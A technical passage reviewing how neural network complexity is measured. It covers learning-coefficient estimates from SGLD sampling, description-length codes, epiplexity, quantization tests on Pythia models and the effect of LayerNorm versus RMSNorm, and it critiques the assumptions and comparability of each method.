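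A chain that moves far from the trained weights can give an uninformative estimate. In a separate sweep, Ji and colleagues used a very high temperature ($n\beta = 1.77$) and a weak pull toward the starting weights. At the final checkpoint, the whole model's loss on closing brackets was 1.38, but the average along the chain was 10.56, close to the 10.83 of uniform guessing over the vocabulary. If chains from every checkpoint reach roughly the same high loss, then $\hat\lambda$ is roughly $n\beta$ times the difference between a constant and the starting loss, and it rises over training simply because the network improves. The correlation between the estimate and the negative of the starting loss was about 0.99 over all 154 checkpoints, but it was much weaker after step 2,000, so the starting loss does not fully explain the estimate.

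None of these tests used the exact settings of the published Pythia estimates, which included a preconditioner and a stronger pull than is standard. The direction of the problem across model sizes is still fairly clear. Common initializations give weights a variance inversely proportional to layer width. In a network 16 times as wide, typical weights therefore start a quarter as large, so the same $\gamma$ allows four times as much movement relative to the weights. If the larger network also gets shorter chains with smaller steps, this has the opposite effect, but the two may not cancel.

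The length of the chain matters less for ranking parts of one model. When Ji and colleagues averaged over only the last 60 steps of each chain instead of all of them, the estimates grew by a median factor of 1.89. The loss was still rising during those 60 steps in about 90% of chains, so those chains had not converged. Yet the ranking of the 144 components hardly changed, with a median correlation of 0.994 between the two versions. This comparison is much easier than one between a 14M model and a 6.9B model, because all the heads shared one set of settings and all the MLP blocks shared another.

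### Temperature and the patterns in the data

Chen and Murfet study temperature through the data distribution. They use a version of singular value decomposition to split the distribution of token sequences into patterns called modes, each with a strength. For certain pairs of tokens, the strength is the square root of the pair's probability, so a pair with probability 1 in 10,000 has strength 0.01. Deleting all the modes with strength below some cutoff leaves a simplified distribution that keeps only the common patterns.

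Their theorem compares two SGLD chains with the same starting point and the same noise, one run on the real distribution and one on the simplified one. Leaving out small sampling terms, and with a constant step size, the two estimates differ by less than

$$\frac{n\beta\,QA}{\gamma/(n\beta)-M} + 2n\beta B.$$

$A$ and $B$ bound how much the deleted modes can change the gradient and the loss, respectively. $Q$ and $M$ bound how fast the loss and its gradient vary with the weights. If the network has not learned the rare patterns and cannot easily start learning them, $A$ and $B$ are small and the estimator gives nearly the same result for both distributions. This may explain why estimates look sensible even though a language model is almost never at a true minimum of its loss. It could be at a minimum for the patterns it has learned, though Chen and Murfet say they do not completely resolve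 the question.

The bound has a factor of $n\beta$, so keeping it small at a larger $\beta$ requires smaller $A$ and $B$, which means deleting fewer modes. Chen and Murfet conclude that the inverse temperature controls the resolution of the estimate, with larger values bringing in rarer patterns. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* describes this as proved, but the theorem only gives an upper bound on a difference, and the difference need not grow with $\beta$ just because the bound does. The conclusion is still plausible, and it agrees with the quadratic formula, in which a larger $\beta$ brings in directions of lower curvature.

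The theorem also requires $M < \gamma/(n\beta)$. Since $M$ is at least as large as every curvature, each $s\mu$ must be below 1, so no direction can contribute more than a quarter to the estimate, half of its full value. The proof therefore covers only cases where the estimator does not yet count directions properly. Chen and Murfet's own runs on Pythia-6.9B use $n\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 300$, so the condition is $M < 30$. They found no curvature measurements for large transformers, and the nearest figure they cite is a largest eigenvalue of 150 in a small residual network.

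If the resolution account is right, using the same $\beta$ for two networks does not make their estimates fully comparable. A larger language model differs from a smaller one mostly in the rarer patterns it has learned, and an estimate at low $\beta$ would miss those patterns. When the datasets differ, estimates at the same $\beta$ could cover most of the learnable patterns in one dataset but only the most common ones in the other.

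### Negative estimates

Estimates of a learning coefficient can be negative, although the true value cannot. In the Pythia-1B tests with the standard settings, the estimate was negative in at least 21 of the 24 cases for every combination of step size and temperature. At $\eta = 10^{-5}$, the median was $-172$ with $n\beta = 636$ and $-544$ with $n\beta = 1{,}700$. The estimates were negative because the chains found losses below their starting loss, as the gradient's weak push still fine-tuned the model on the data used for the measurement.

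Ji and colleagues work out the simplest case. Take one weight with loss $\tfrac12(u-b)^2$ and start the chain at $u = 0$, a distance $b$ from the minimum. Writing $k$ for $n\beta$, the expected estimate is

$$\frac{k}{2(k+\gamma)} - \frac{k^2b^2(k+2\gamma)}{2(k+\gamma)^2}.$$

With $k = 30$ and $\gamma = 300$, this contribution is 0.045 when $b = 0$ and falls to zero when $b$ is about 0.13. At $b = 1$ it is $-2.56$, enough to cancel the contributions of 56 similar directions that have reached their minimum. A negative total is an obvious warning, but the error is harder to notice when a network is only slightly undertrained, because the estimate is then positive but too low. A large model and a small one trained on the same number of tokens are unlikely to be equally far from their minima, so part of the difference between their estimates would come from undertraining rather than complexity.

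One fix is to replace the ordinary loss with the divergence from the trained network's own predictions. The starting point is then a minimum by construction, so the estimate cannot be negative. Ji and colleagues use this version for their local measurements. However, it measures a slightly different quantity, which is how tightly the network's current predictions, rather than the data, constrain the weights.

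### Calibration on deep linear networks

To check a sampler's estimates, we need networks whose true learning coefficients are known, such as deep linear networks. A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn, with no activation function between them. It can therefore compute only linear functions, but its weights have complicated symmetries. The two-weight model is the smallest example.

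Miki Aoyagi published a formula in 2024 for the smallest coefficient among the optimal settings of such a network. When all $N$ layers have width $h$ and the target matrix has rank $r$, it simplifies to

$$\lambda = rh - \frac{r^2}{2} + \frac{(N+1)(h-r)^2}{4N} + \frac{q(N-q)}{4N},$$

where $q$ is the remainder when $h-r$ is divided by $N$. With $h = 1{,}000$, $r = 250$ and ten layers, $\lambda$ is about 373,000, compared with 5 million for a regular model with the same 10 million weights. A single layer of width 1,000 can compute exactly the same functions with a million weights, and its $\lambda$ is 500,000. The network with ten times as many weights has the lower coefficient. True values in the hundreds of thousands also put the Pythia estimates in perspective, though a language model need not resemble a linear network.

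*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) used these networks to benchmark five samplers on two kinds of optimal solution. For the most degenerate solutions, which have the smallest $\lambda$, Aoyagi's formula gives the true value, and the tests covered networks with up to about 100 million parameters and as many as 40 layers. For more typical solutions, finding the true value requires solving a series of integer optimization problems, which limited the tests to about 10,000 parameters.

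Every sampler could get the average right at some step size, but plain SGLD did so only at step sizes where a significant fraction of its chains diverged. Two adaptive versions, which adjust the step for each weight as the optimizers RMSProp and Adam do, were accurate over a wider range and ordered more pairs of networks correctly. Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend the RMSProp version because it fails visibly. When its step size is too large, its estimates jump to orders of magnitude above half the parameter count, which is the largest value the true learning coefficient can have. The Adam version's estimates get worse gradually, with no clear sign of failure.

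They also compared the RMSProp version with plain SGLD on single attention heads of a small transformer. The true values are unknown there, so they tested whether the estimates were stable. The RMSProp version's estimates were again more consistent.

These results are encouraging for comparisons between architectures, since the networks within each size class differed in width and depth. But many of the pairs were easy to rank. In the class with about 10 million parameters, widths ranged from 500 to 2,000, and by Aoyagi's formula the true coefficients can differ by a factor of more than 20. Ranking such networks correctly is only weak evidence that the estimator could detect a difference of 10%.

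The errors also depended on the kind of solution. Plain SGLD underestimated the learning coefficient at the most degenerate solutions but was accurate at typical ones, where the adaptive samplers overestimated it. So if two networks have reached different kinds of solutions, subtracting one estimate from the other does not cancel the error, even with identical settings.

Deep linear networks are also an easier test than other models in one respect. Their coefficients always equal half the number of locally constrained directions, counted in a suitable sense. In other models, half that number is only an upper bound, and the coefficient can be lower, as it is for the loss $u^2v^4$, whose coefficient is 1/4. Even for deep linear networks, there is no proof that the samplers work. The usual convergence theorems assume that the gradient grows no faster than linearly with distance, but the loss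 of an $N$-layer linear network is a polynomial of degree $2N$. Hitchcock and Hoogland call the success of local sampling an open theoretical problem.

### Using more than one temperature

Since no single temperature is safe, a natural repair is to measure at several and extrapolate. For a model whose constrained directions all have the same curvature $\mu$, the quadratic formula rearranges to

$$\frac{1}{\hat\lambda} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(1+\frac{1}{s\mu}\right),$$

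so plotting $1/\hat\lambda$ against $1/s$ gives a straight line that meets the vertical axis at $1/\lambda$. Two measurements are enough. The estimates for models C and D at $n\beta = 10$ and $n\beta = 30$ recover 500 and 50 exactly.

The method fails when the curvatures vary. A network that combines C and D has 1,100 constrained directions and a true $\lambda$ of 550. The estimates at the same two temperatures are 54.6 and 90.9, and the straight line through them gives 136. A more elaborate curve could be more accurate, but it would require an assumption about directions too flat to measurably affect either estimate.

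The spread of the losses along a chain offers a cheaper check. For any loss, with the pull held fixed, Ji and colleagues give the relation

$$\frac{d\hat\lambda}{d\log(n\beta)} = \hat\lambda - (n\beta)^2\operatorname{Var}(L_n).$$

If the estimate has levelled off, the left side is zero and the variance term is also an estimate of $\lambda$. If the variance term is much smaller than $\hat\lambda$, the estimate is still climbing. At $s = 0.1$, where C and D both score 45.5, the variance term is 4.1 for C and 41.3 for D, so one run at one temperature is enough to show that D's score is nearly final and C's is not. This check requires that the chain has converged and that the losses come from the same data at every step, because noise from random batches would inflate the variance. For a quadratic loss, the variance term has the same form as the learning capacity of Chen, Chang and Chaudhari.

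The estimate never levelled off in Pythia-1B. Ji and colleagues computed the distribution of Fisher eigenvalues for all 144 components at all 154 checkpoints, using only products of the Fisher matrix with random vectors, and then evaluated the quadratic formula without sampling. With weights measured relative to their typical size, the estimate was still growing roughly as $s^{0.6}$ between $s = 10^4$ and $s = 10^6$, so every tenfold increase in $s$ multiplied it by about four. The spectrum had no gap between constrained and free directions, as in Vaintrob's matrix example. Direct sampling could not reach the same range because many chains failed convergence tests at the largest inverse temperatures.

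Without a plateau, comparing whole curves of $\hat\lambda$ against $s$ is safer, as with MacKay's count. The eigenvalue method makes such curves practical to compute for single components of a billion-parameter model, and it needs no step size or chain length. Its estimate still depends on the units of the weights, and a direction in which the loss rises as $u^4$ adds 0 to the estimate instead of 1/4.

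## Description length and the choice of code

The sampling estimates of the learning coefficient depend on how far the weights move and in what units. Description length is measured in bits, so it doesn't require a distance between weights. Suppose Alice has the labels for a set of images, Bob has only the images, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same trained network, a label with predicted probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so the length of the whole message is about the network's total log loss in bits. If Bob doesn't have the trained network, Alice must send that too, and the number of extra bits measures the network's complexity.

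### Two ways to send a model

A two-part code sends the weights and then the labels. Its length is

$$L(w) - \sum_i \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i, w),$$

where $L(w)$ is the number of bits that the weights take under an agreed scheme.

A prequential code sends no weights. Alice and Bob start from identical untrained networks and agree on a training procedure. Alice encodes the first label using the network's prediction, both of them train on that label, Alice encodes the next one using the updated network, and so on. The length is

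$$\sum_i -\log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i, \hat w_{i-1}),$$

where $\hat w_{i-1}$ are the weights after training on the first $i-1$ examples. At the end, Bob has all the labels and can reproduce the final network. Retraining after every label would be too slow, so researchers encode the labels in blocks and retrain between blocks.

The number of bits a parameter adds depends on the code, even for a biased coin, which has only one parameter. Suppose 100 flips give 80 heads. A code that uses a probability of 0.8 for heads takes 72.2 bits, but Bob does not know the 0.8. Alice can send the number of heads first, which takes another 6.7 bits. Alternatively, they can both predict each flip by Laplace's rule, which gives heads a probability of $(k+1)/(t+2)$ after $k$ heads in $t$ flips. This takes only 3.3 bits more than the original 72.2.

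### The classical expansion

For regular models, there is a limit to how well any code can do. In 1996 Jorma Rissanen worked out the smallest excess over the best-fitting weights that a code can guarantee for every possible dataset. With $d$ weights in a bounded range and a large sample size $n$, it is approximately

$$\frac d2\log\frac{n}{2\pi} + \log\int\sqrt{\det F(w)}\,dw,$$

where $F$ is the Fisher matrix. Vijay Balasubramanian reached the same terms by averaging over the Jeffreys prior. Apart from a constant, the first term is the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion, $\tfrac d2\log n$. The integral is the volume of the weight space in the Fisher metric, so it grows with the number of distributions that the model can produce and the data can tell apart. For the coin, the integral is $\pi$ and the formula gives 3.65 bits at $n = 100$. Laplace's rule did better on 80 heads, but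 on 100 heads in a row its excess is 6.7 bits.

Neither term depends on the coordinates. If $J$ is the matrix of first derivatives of $w$ with respect to new coordinates $u$, the Fisher matrix becomes $J^{\mathsf T}FJ$, so $\sqrt{\det F}$ gains a factor $|\det J|$. Since $dw = |\det J|\,du$, the integral over $u$ equals the integral over $w$. In the one-weight model $g(x) = cx$, where $F = 2$, the integral for $c$ between 1 and 8 is $7\sqrt2$. Writing $c = u^3$ changes the integrand to $3\sqrt2\,u^2$ and the range to 1 to 2, which again gives $7\sqrt2$.

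We still have to choose a range for the weights, because the integral for $g$ over all values of $c$ is infinite. The formula also fails for singular models such as $f(x) = abx$, where the integral is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity.

### The case for bits as a common unit

Bits seem like the ideal unit for comparing architectures. A transformer and a decision tree share no weight space, but both can encode the same labels, and the difference between the two code lengths is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they assign to those labels. Code length also has a natural zero, so ratios are meaningful. Rescaling a trained ReLU network doesn't change its predictions, so its log loss stays the same.

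No code can give every function a short description. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) points out that at most $2^k$ predictors can have descriptions of $k$ bits or fewer. This follows from Kraft's inequality, $\sum 2^{-\ell} \le 1$, which holds for the word lengths $\ell$ of any code whose words need no separators. A code that gives some functions short descriptions must therefore give others longer ones. The parameter count is, up to a constant factor, the description length under a code that stores every weight with the same number of bits.

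Description length is at its best with random labels. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) proves that if $n$ labels are drawn at random from $K$ classes, any code needs at least $n\log_2K - \delta - 1$ bits, with probability at least $1 - 2^{-\delta}$. A network with enough weights can memorize such labels, but no architecture makes them compressible.

The same paper also shows how much description length depends on the code. Besides two-part and prequential codes, it tests a variational code, which sends a distribution over weights instead of exact values. The variational length is the divergence of that distribution from an agreed prior, plus the expected log loss. The table gives lengths in thousands of bits for the labels of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets.

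| Code | MNIST length | Test accuracy | CIFAR-10 length | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Two-part, 32 bits per weight | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Two-part, compressed network | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Two-part, weights in a random subspace | over 9.28 | 90% | over 92.8 | 70% |
| Variational | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |
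| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

(The paper's text gives 24.1 for the variational code on MNIST.) The three two-part figures are lower bounds because they leave out the bits needed to encode the labels. The rows describe different networks, since Blier and Ollivier chose the best network separately for the variational and prequential codes and took the two-part figures from other studies. But differences between the networks cannot explain a range from 4,100 to 8.6 million bits when all of them classify at least 98% of digits correctly.

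For regular models, the two-part, Bayesian and prequential lengths agree up to a bounded term under strong assumptions. Blier and Ollivier say deep networks do not usually satisfy these assumptions. Every practical length is only an upper bound on the shortest possible one, so if network A has a shorter description than network B, A may be simpler, or someone may have found a better way to compress it.

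### The architecture as a reference machine

Kolmogorov complexity seems to remove the arbitrary choice of code by using the best program of any kind. If $K_U(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that makes a universal computer $U$ print a string $x$, the invariance theorem states that for any other universal computer $V$,

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le C,$$

where $C$ does not depend on $x$. The proof is short: a program for $U$ also works on $V$ if we put a translator in front of it, and the translator has a fixed length.

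Switching computers can therefore change the difference between two strings' complexities by up to $2C$, so their order is guaranteed to stay the same only if the difference is larger than that. No algorithm computes $K$, so researchers have to choose a particular code anyway.

For neural networks, the architecture and the prior act as the reference machine, and the weights act as the program. For example, Lau and colleagues describe a model with one weight $w$ between 0 and 1 that computes $w^8f_1(x) + (1-w^8)f_2(x)$. If Alice and Bob use $\log_2(1/v)$ bits for a function that occupies a fraction $v$ of the weight range, specifying $f_1$ to within a mixing error of 1% takes 9.6 bits, and specifying $f_2$ takes 0.8. Replacing $w^8$ with $1-(1-w)^8$ swaps the two code lengths, although the model can still compute exactly the same functions.

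The invariance theorem does not limit this difference, because neither version of the model is a universal computer that can run a translator. At a tolerance of 0.01%, the description lengths are 16.3 and 1.7 bits, so the gap has grown from 8.8 bits to 14.6, and it keeps growing as the tolerance shrinks. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) brings codes for transformers closer to the universal ideal. One of its codes lets Alice adapt the prior to the data but counts the bits needed to send the prior's parameters. This makes the choice of prior less arbitrary, though Alice and Bob must still agree on how to encode those parameters.

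With a prequential code, the training procedure is also part of the machine. Blier and Ollivier trained similar VGG networks, a type of convolutional network, with and without data augmentation and batch normalization, and got different description lengths. After 1,000 examples, the better version encoded CIFAR-10 labels in fewer bits than uniform guessing, but it needed 5,000 to make up for its poor early predictions. A large network can therefore have a long description because it learns badly from its first few hundred examples, even if its final solution is simple. Letting Alice and Bob switch between models as the labels are sent reduces this extra length.

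The description length also depends on the starting weights. If Alice and Bob both begin with a pretrained language model, its billions of weights add nothing to the length, and only what it learns afterwards counts. So a prequential comparison between a pretrained network and one trained from scratch mostly compares what Alice and Bob already share in each case.

### Separating the model from the data

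A prequential length covers the labels and the model together. To get the length of the model alone, we have to subtract the number of bits needed to encode the labels given the model, and researchers disagree about how to measure that number.

*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) defines the prequential regret as the prequential length minus the final network's loss on the training labels. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) instead subtracts the final network's loss on the same number of new examples to get the excess description length. The two measures can differ by the full prequential length. Suppose a network memorizes 60,000 random digit labels, and its predictions for images it has not yet seen stay uniform throughout training. The prequential length is 199,000 bits and the final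 training loss is zero, so the regret is 199,000 bits. The loss on 60,000 new examples is also 199,000 bits, so the excess description length is zero.

Both results are reasonable, because the regret includes everything the network has stored about its training set, while the excess description length includes only what helps with new data. But only the regret meets Neyshabur and colleagues' condition that complexity should be lower for real labels than for random ones.

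Yang and colleagues prove that if Alice and Bob base their code on the distribution of weights that their training algorithm produces as labels vary, the regret is, on average, at least the description length of the trained weights. This distribution differs across architectures and algorithms, so the theorem does not supply a common code. It also requires a condition that Yang and colleagues cannot check directly and that fails when a network underfits or memorizes strongly.

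The regret had a linear correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test loss across 540 residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different depths, batch sizes, weight decay, dropout and seeds. An estimate of the information that the weights hold about the training set had a correlation of only 0.25 with that gap. On CIFAR-100, with 99 networks, the regret's correlation was similarly strong, apart from three badly underfitted networks with negative regret.

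This correlation follows partly from the definitions. The prequential length is the sum of the losses on examples that the network has not yet trained on, and the regret is that sum minus the final training loss. The generalization gap is also a loss on unseen examples minus the final training loss. The regret per example is therefore close to an average of generalization gaps at smaller sample sizes, and a network that overfits 40,000 images will usually overfit 50,000.

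Their bound on test error adds no support. For deterministic training, the description has to specify which $m$ of the $m+n$ examples formed the training set, and this alone raises the bound to 100% error, regardless of the regret. The bound rules out only outcomes with probability below $1/\binom{m+n}{m}$, but under a random split, even a network that gets every test example wrong has at least that probability.

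For comparisons between sizes, Donoway and colleagues suggest dividing the excess description length by the number of examples, tokens or trainable weights. The choice of divisor can change the ranking. A network that absorbs 2 million bits in 10 million weights has learned more in total than one that absorbs 1 million bits in 1 million weights, but it has learned only 0.2 bits per weight, compared with 1 for the smaller network.

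### Rankings that reverse with more data

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) presents the description length of the final model as the area under the learning curve above its final loss. On this view, a model is simple if it needs few examples to learn. But learning curves can cross, so the ranking of models by simplicity can depend on the number of examples sent.

*Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) found such reversals in practice. It compared representations of the same data by training a small classifier, called a probe, on each one and computing the prequential length of the labels. The tasks were recognizing MNIST digits and labelling parts of speech from the layers of ELMo, a pretrained language model. Lengths are in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

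| Task and representation | Small sample | Large sample |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, features from a CIFAR-10 network | 123 | 2,165 |
| Digits, raw pixels | 147 | 5,002 |
| Digits, autoencoder features | 94 | 4,898 |
| Parts of speech, ELMo layer 0 | 885 | 92,403 |
| Parts of speech, ELMo layer 1 | 1,009 | 52,649 |
| Parts of speech, ELMo layer 2 | 1,018 | 65,469 |

The small and large samples had 60 and 31,936 items for the digit task, and 461 and 474,838 for the part-of-speech task. On both tasks, the representation with the shortest description length on the small sample did not have the shortest on the large one. On the part-of-speech task, ELMo layer 0 went from shortest to longest.

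Whitney and colleagues explain the effect with a parity task, where the label indicates whether a hidden subset of $d$ input bits contains an odd number of ones. They compare two representations, a noisy copy of the label and the raw input. If $d = 100$ and the copy is wrong 10% of the time, encoding the labels from the noisy copy takes 0.47 bits per label, however many labels there are. Encoding them from the raw input takes about 1 bit per label until the learner has seen 100 independent examples, after which it can solve for the subset and needs no more bits. The noisy copy therefore gives the shorter description for up to 213 labels, and the raw input does after that.

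Their repair is to fix a loss tolerance $\varepsilon$ instead of the sample size. The surplus description length is

$$\sum_{i=1}^\infty \max(0,\, L_i - \varepsilon),$$

where $L_i$ is the expected loss after training on $i$ examples. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it was 2,765 for ELMo layer 1 and 7,070 for layer 2. For layer 0, they could say only that it exceeded 40,883, because the probe never reached the tolerance. This is an improvement, since the measure no longer names a winner when there is too little data to solve the task.

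But the ranking can now depend on $\varepsilon$. In the parity example, at a tolerance of 0.5 bits, the noisy copy has a surplus of zero and the raw input has a surplus of about 50. At 0.1 bits, the raw input's surplus is about 90 and the noisy copy's is infinite. Choosing the tolerance is part of choosing the question, as choosing the sample size was. The measure still depends on the probe and how it learns, as Whitney and colleagues acknowledge.

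### Bits per byte

Language models add a problem of units, because their loss is usually an average per token and each model's tokenizer determines what counts as a token. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces produces fewer tokens, but each one is harder to predict.

Suppose model A has a loss of 2.0 nats per token and its tokens average 4 bytes, while model B has a loss of 2.3 and its tokens average 5 bytes. A has the lower loss per token. But sending the text takes

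$$\frac{2.0}{4\ln 2} = 0.72 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{2.3}{5\ln 2} = 0.66$$

bits per byte, so B compresses it better. The number of bytes belongs to the text and the number of tokens to the tokenizer, so only bits per byte allow a fair comparison.

The conversion works only for the same text. In UTF-8, an English letter takes one byte and a Russian letter takes two, so bits per byte for English and Russian text are not comparable. The usual calculation also slightly overstates the description length, because most strings can be cut into tokens in several ways and it counts only the one the tokenizer produces.

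### Compression bounds

Description length also limits how far test error can exceed training error. Choose a code for models before seeing the data, and let $\ell(h)$ be the length of model $h$ in bits. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model satisfies

$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ell(h)\ln2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality to limit the chance of failure for each model to $\delta2^{-\ell(h)}$. By Kraft's inequality, these chances add up to at most $\delta$.

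Whether the bound is useful depends on the code. With 60,000 MNIST examples, $\delta = 0.05$ and the model lengths from Blier and Ollivier's table, the square-root term in the bound is 7.0 for 32-bit weights, 1.5 for compressed networks and 0.23 for weights in a random subspace. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only for the subspace code.

Sanae Lotfi and colleagues applied the same principle to language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2024). They restricted training to weights that compress well, and the resulting bounds were better than random guessing. Log loss has no maximum, so they mixed a little uniform guessing into the predictions. With a share $\alpha$ of uniform guessing over $V$ possible tokens, the loss cannot exceed $\log(V/\alpha)$, so the bound also depends on vocabulary size. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably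 Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), by Marc Finzi and others, argues that the guaranteed gap between training loss and loss on new data shrinks as models and their training data grow together. A tighter bound for a larger model does not mean that the model is simpler, because the gap depends on $\ell(h)/n$, and $n$ also grows.

### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, turn the question around and ask how much structure a dataset offers to a learner with limited computing time. Among all programs $P$ that run within a time $T$, they choose the one that minimizes

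$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right],$$

where $|P|$ is the program's length in bits and $X$ is the whole dataset. The length of the best program is the epiplexity of the data, and the remaining term is its time-bounded entropy. Random noise has almost no epiplexity because a short program that guesses uniformly does as well as any other.

In practice, the search is over neural networks instead of all programs, and $|P|$ is estimated in two ways. The prequential estimate is the area under the loss curve and above the final loss. It is the difference between two upper bounds, so it is not itself an upper bound. The requential estimate encodes a training run in which a student network learns from data that a teacher network generates. The length of this code is mainly the sum of the divergences between teacher and student at each step. This estimate gives an actual code for the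 student, but it takes 2 to 10 times as long to compute as the prequential estimate.

The prequential estimate was typically several times larger than the requential one, though the two ranked datasets similarly. It would be a serious error, then, to compare a prequential estimate for one dataset with a requential estimate for another. Finzi and colleagues also warn that using one method throughout does not guarantee results that agree with the other's.

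With the same budget of $6\times10^{18}$ arithmetic operations, web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. Over 99% of the information in the images was random. Epiplexity also depended on the format of the data. It was higher when the final board position came before the moves of a chess game than when it came after them. Converting images to tokens by vector quantization, which replaces patches of an image with entries from a fixed list, also raised the estimate considerably. Unlike the change from tokens to bytes, no conversion factor can undo this change, because the network is learning a different dataset.

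More computing time usually raises epiplexity, but it can lower it. In one experiment, networks predicted the result of applying a simple rule many times to a row of cells. As the computing budget grew, they learned a larger number of approximate patterns, and the estimated epiplexity rose. Above a certain budget, a network that applied the rule step by step became the better choice, and the estimate fell abruptly.

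Finzi and colleagues also calculate epiplexity from scaling laws, which describe how loss falls with data. If the excess loss after $D$ tokens is $(D_0/D)^b$, with $b$ below 1, the area under the curve up to $n$ tokens is

$$\int_0^n\left[\left(\frac{D_0}{D}\right)^b - \left(\frac{D_0}{n}\right)^b\right]dD = \frac{b}{1-b}\,D_0^{\,b}\,n^{1-b}.$$

With $b = 0.3$, ten times as much data gives five times the description length. In the classical expansion, description length grows only as $\log n$, because the excess loss falls as $1/n$. A network whose scaling law has $b$ below 1 is therefore still far from the regime where a single coefficient times $\log n$ summarizes its complexity.

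### A two-part code for singular models

For singular models, *Compressibility Measures Complexity* replaces the classical expansion with a two-part code whose excess length over the true distribution's own code is

$$\lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O(1),$$

where $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient and $m$ its multiplicity. The construction has three steps:

1. Alice and Bob choose a finite set of distributions such that every distribution the network can produce is within a divergence $\varepsilon$ of one of them.
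2. They give each distribution in the set a code word of length $\log(1/v)$, where $v$ is the fraction of the weight space that comes within about $\varepsilon$ of it.
3. Alice sends the code word for the distribution closest to the best fit, and then the data.

Near the true distribution, $v$ shrinks like $\varepsilon^\lambda$, up to logarithmic factors, so the code word's length is about $\lambda\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The best tolerance is proportional to $1/n$. A finer set lengthens the code word without shortening the encoded data by as much. A set that is $g$ times coarser shortens the code word by only about $\lambda\log g$ but lengthens the encoded data by an amount proportional to $g$.

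The proof assumes independent examples and a network that can represent the true distribution exactly. Its result also depends on the architecture, which acts as the reference machine, because a function gets a short code word if a large share of the architecture's possible weight settings produce it.

### The test on Pythia

The paper tests the link between $\lambda$ and compression on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each checkpoint, the researchers rounded every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced levels. They then found the critical number of levels, the smallest number that raises the loss by no more than 0.5, and plotted it against the estimated local learning coefficient for checkpoints between steps 2,000 and 90,000. Over a large part of training, the points for each model lay close to a straight line, with $R^2$ of at least 0.98.

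The researchers fitted a separate line for each model and left some checkpoints out of the fits. The same estimated coefficient can therefore correspond to different numbers of levels in two models, so the fits can't be used to compare models of different sizes. Total description length also depends on the number of weights. At 16 levels, or 4 bits per weight, the smallest model takes 56 million bits and the largest 27.6 billion.

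Both quantities also rise with training time, and plots of the critical number against the training step look much like plots of it against the coefficient. Two quantities can correlate strongly just because both rise during training. For example, the square root and the logarithm of the step number have an $R^2$ of 0.97 over nine evenly spaced checkpoints from step 10,000 to step 90,000. A stronger test would compare networks at the same step that differ in some other way, such as weight decay.

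Other kinds of compression gave weaker support. When the researchers replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, the largest model's compressibility levelled off late in training while its estimated coefficient kept rising. When they removed attention heads, the results were too irregular to plot against the coefficient.

The theory also predicts a different relationship from the one in the plots. For a critical number of levels $q$ and a loss tolerance $\varepsilon$, the predicted relationship is

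$$\log_2 q \approx \frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac1\varepsilon,$$

so the logarithm of $q$ should be linear in $\lambda$, but the researchers fitted $q$ itself. If $q$ only doubles over the fitted range, the difference hardly matters, because a number and its logarithm are then almost perfectly correlated. The size of the prediction is a bigger problem. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the right-hand side is $\lambda/d$, which cannot exceed $1/2$, so the formula predicts fewer than two levels for every model. It holds only for small tolerances, and 0.5 is not small.

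Even at small tolerances, the formula can allow far too large a spacing, because it compares the volume of a rounding cell with that of the low-loss region without testing whether the cell fits inside. For example, if a model has ten weights between $-1$ and 1 and its loss is $w_1^2$, then $\lambda = 1/2$, and at $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ the formula allows a spacing of about 0.63 for every weight. But $w_1$ needs a spacing of about 0.01. When all weights share one spacing, the most sensitive weight limits it, and $\lambda$ does not measure that weight's sensitivity.

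## What changing the architecture, the size or the dataset does to the numbers

Two networks can get different complexity scores because they learned different things, or because the measure itself depends on architecture, size and dataset. We can separate these causes when only one thing changes and we know from theory or a controlled experiment how much that shifts the score. We can subtract the shift as a fixed offset only if it is the same for every solution the architecture can reach.

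### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

LayerNorm, a common component of transformers, subtracts the mean of a layer's $d$ inputs and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm divides by their root mean square without subtracting the mean. In *The Geometric Cost of Normalization*, Chun (2026) calculates how this choice affects the learning coefficient $\lambda$ of the next weight matrix, which has $m$ outputs.

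LayerNorm makes the inputs sum to zero, so adding the same constant to every entry in one row of the matrix leaves that row's output unchanged. This gives $m$ directions, one per row, that have no effect on the loss, and $\lambda$ falls by $m/2$, from $md/2$ to $m(d-1)/2$. The outputs of RMSNorm lie on a sphere, which does not fit in any plane, so $\lambda$ stays at $md/2$. The proof covers a single linear layer with squared loss and a target that the layer can match exactly. Chun conjectures the same drop for each normalized layer of a deep network.

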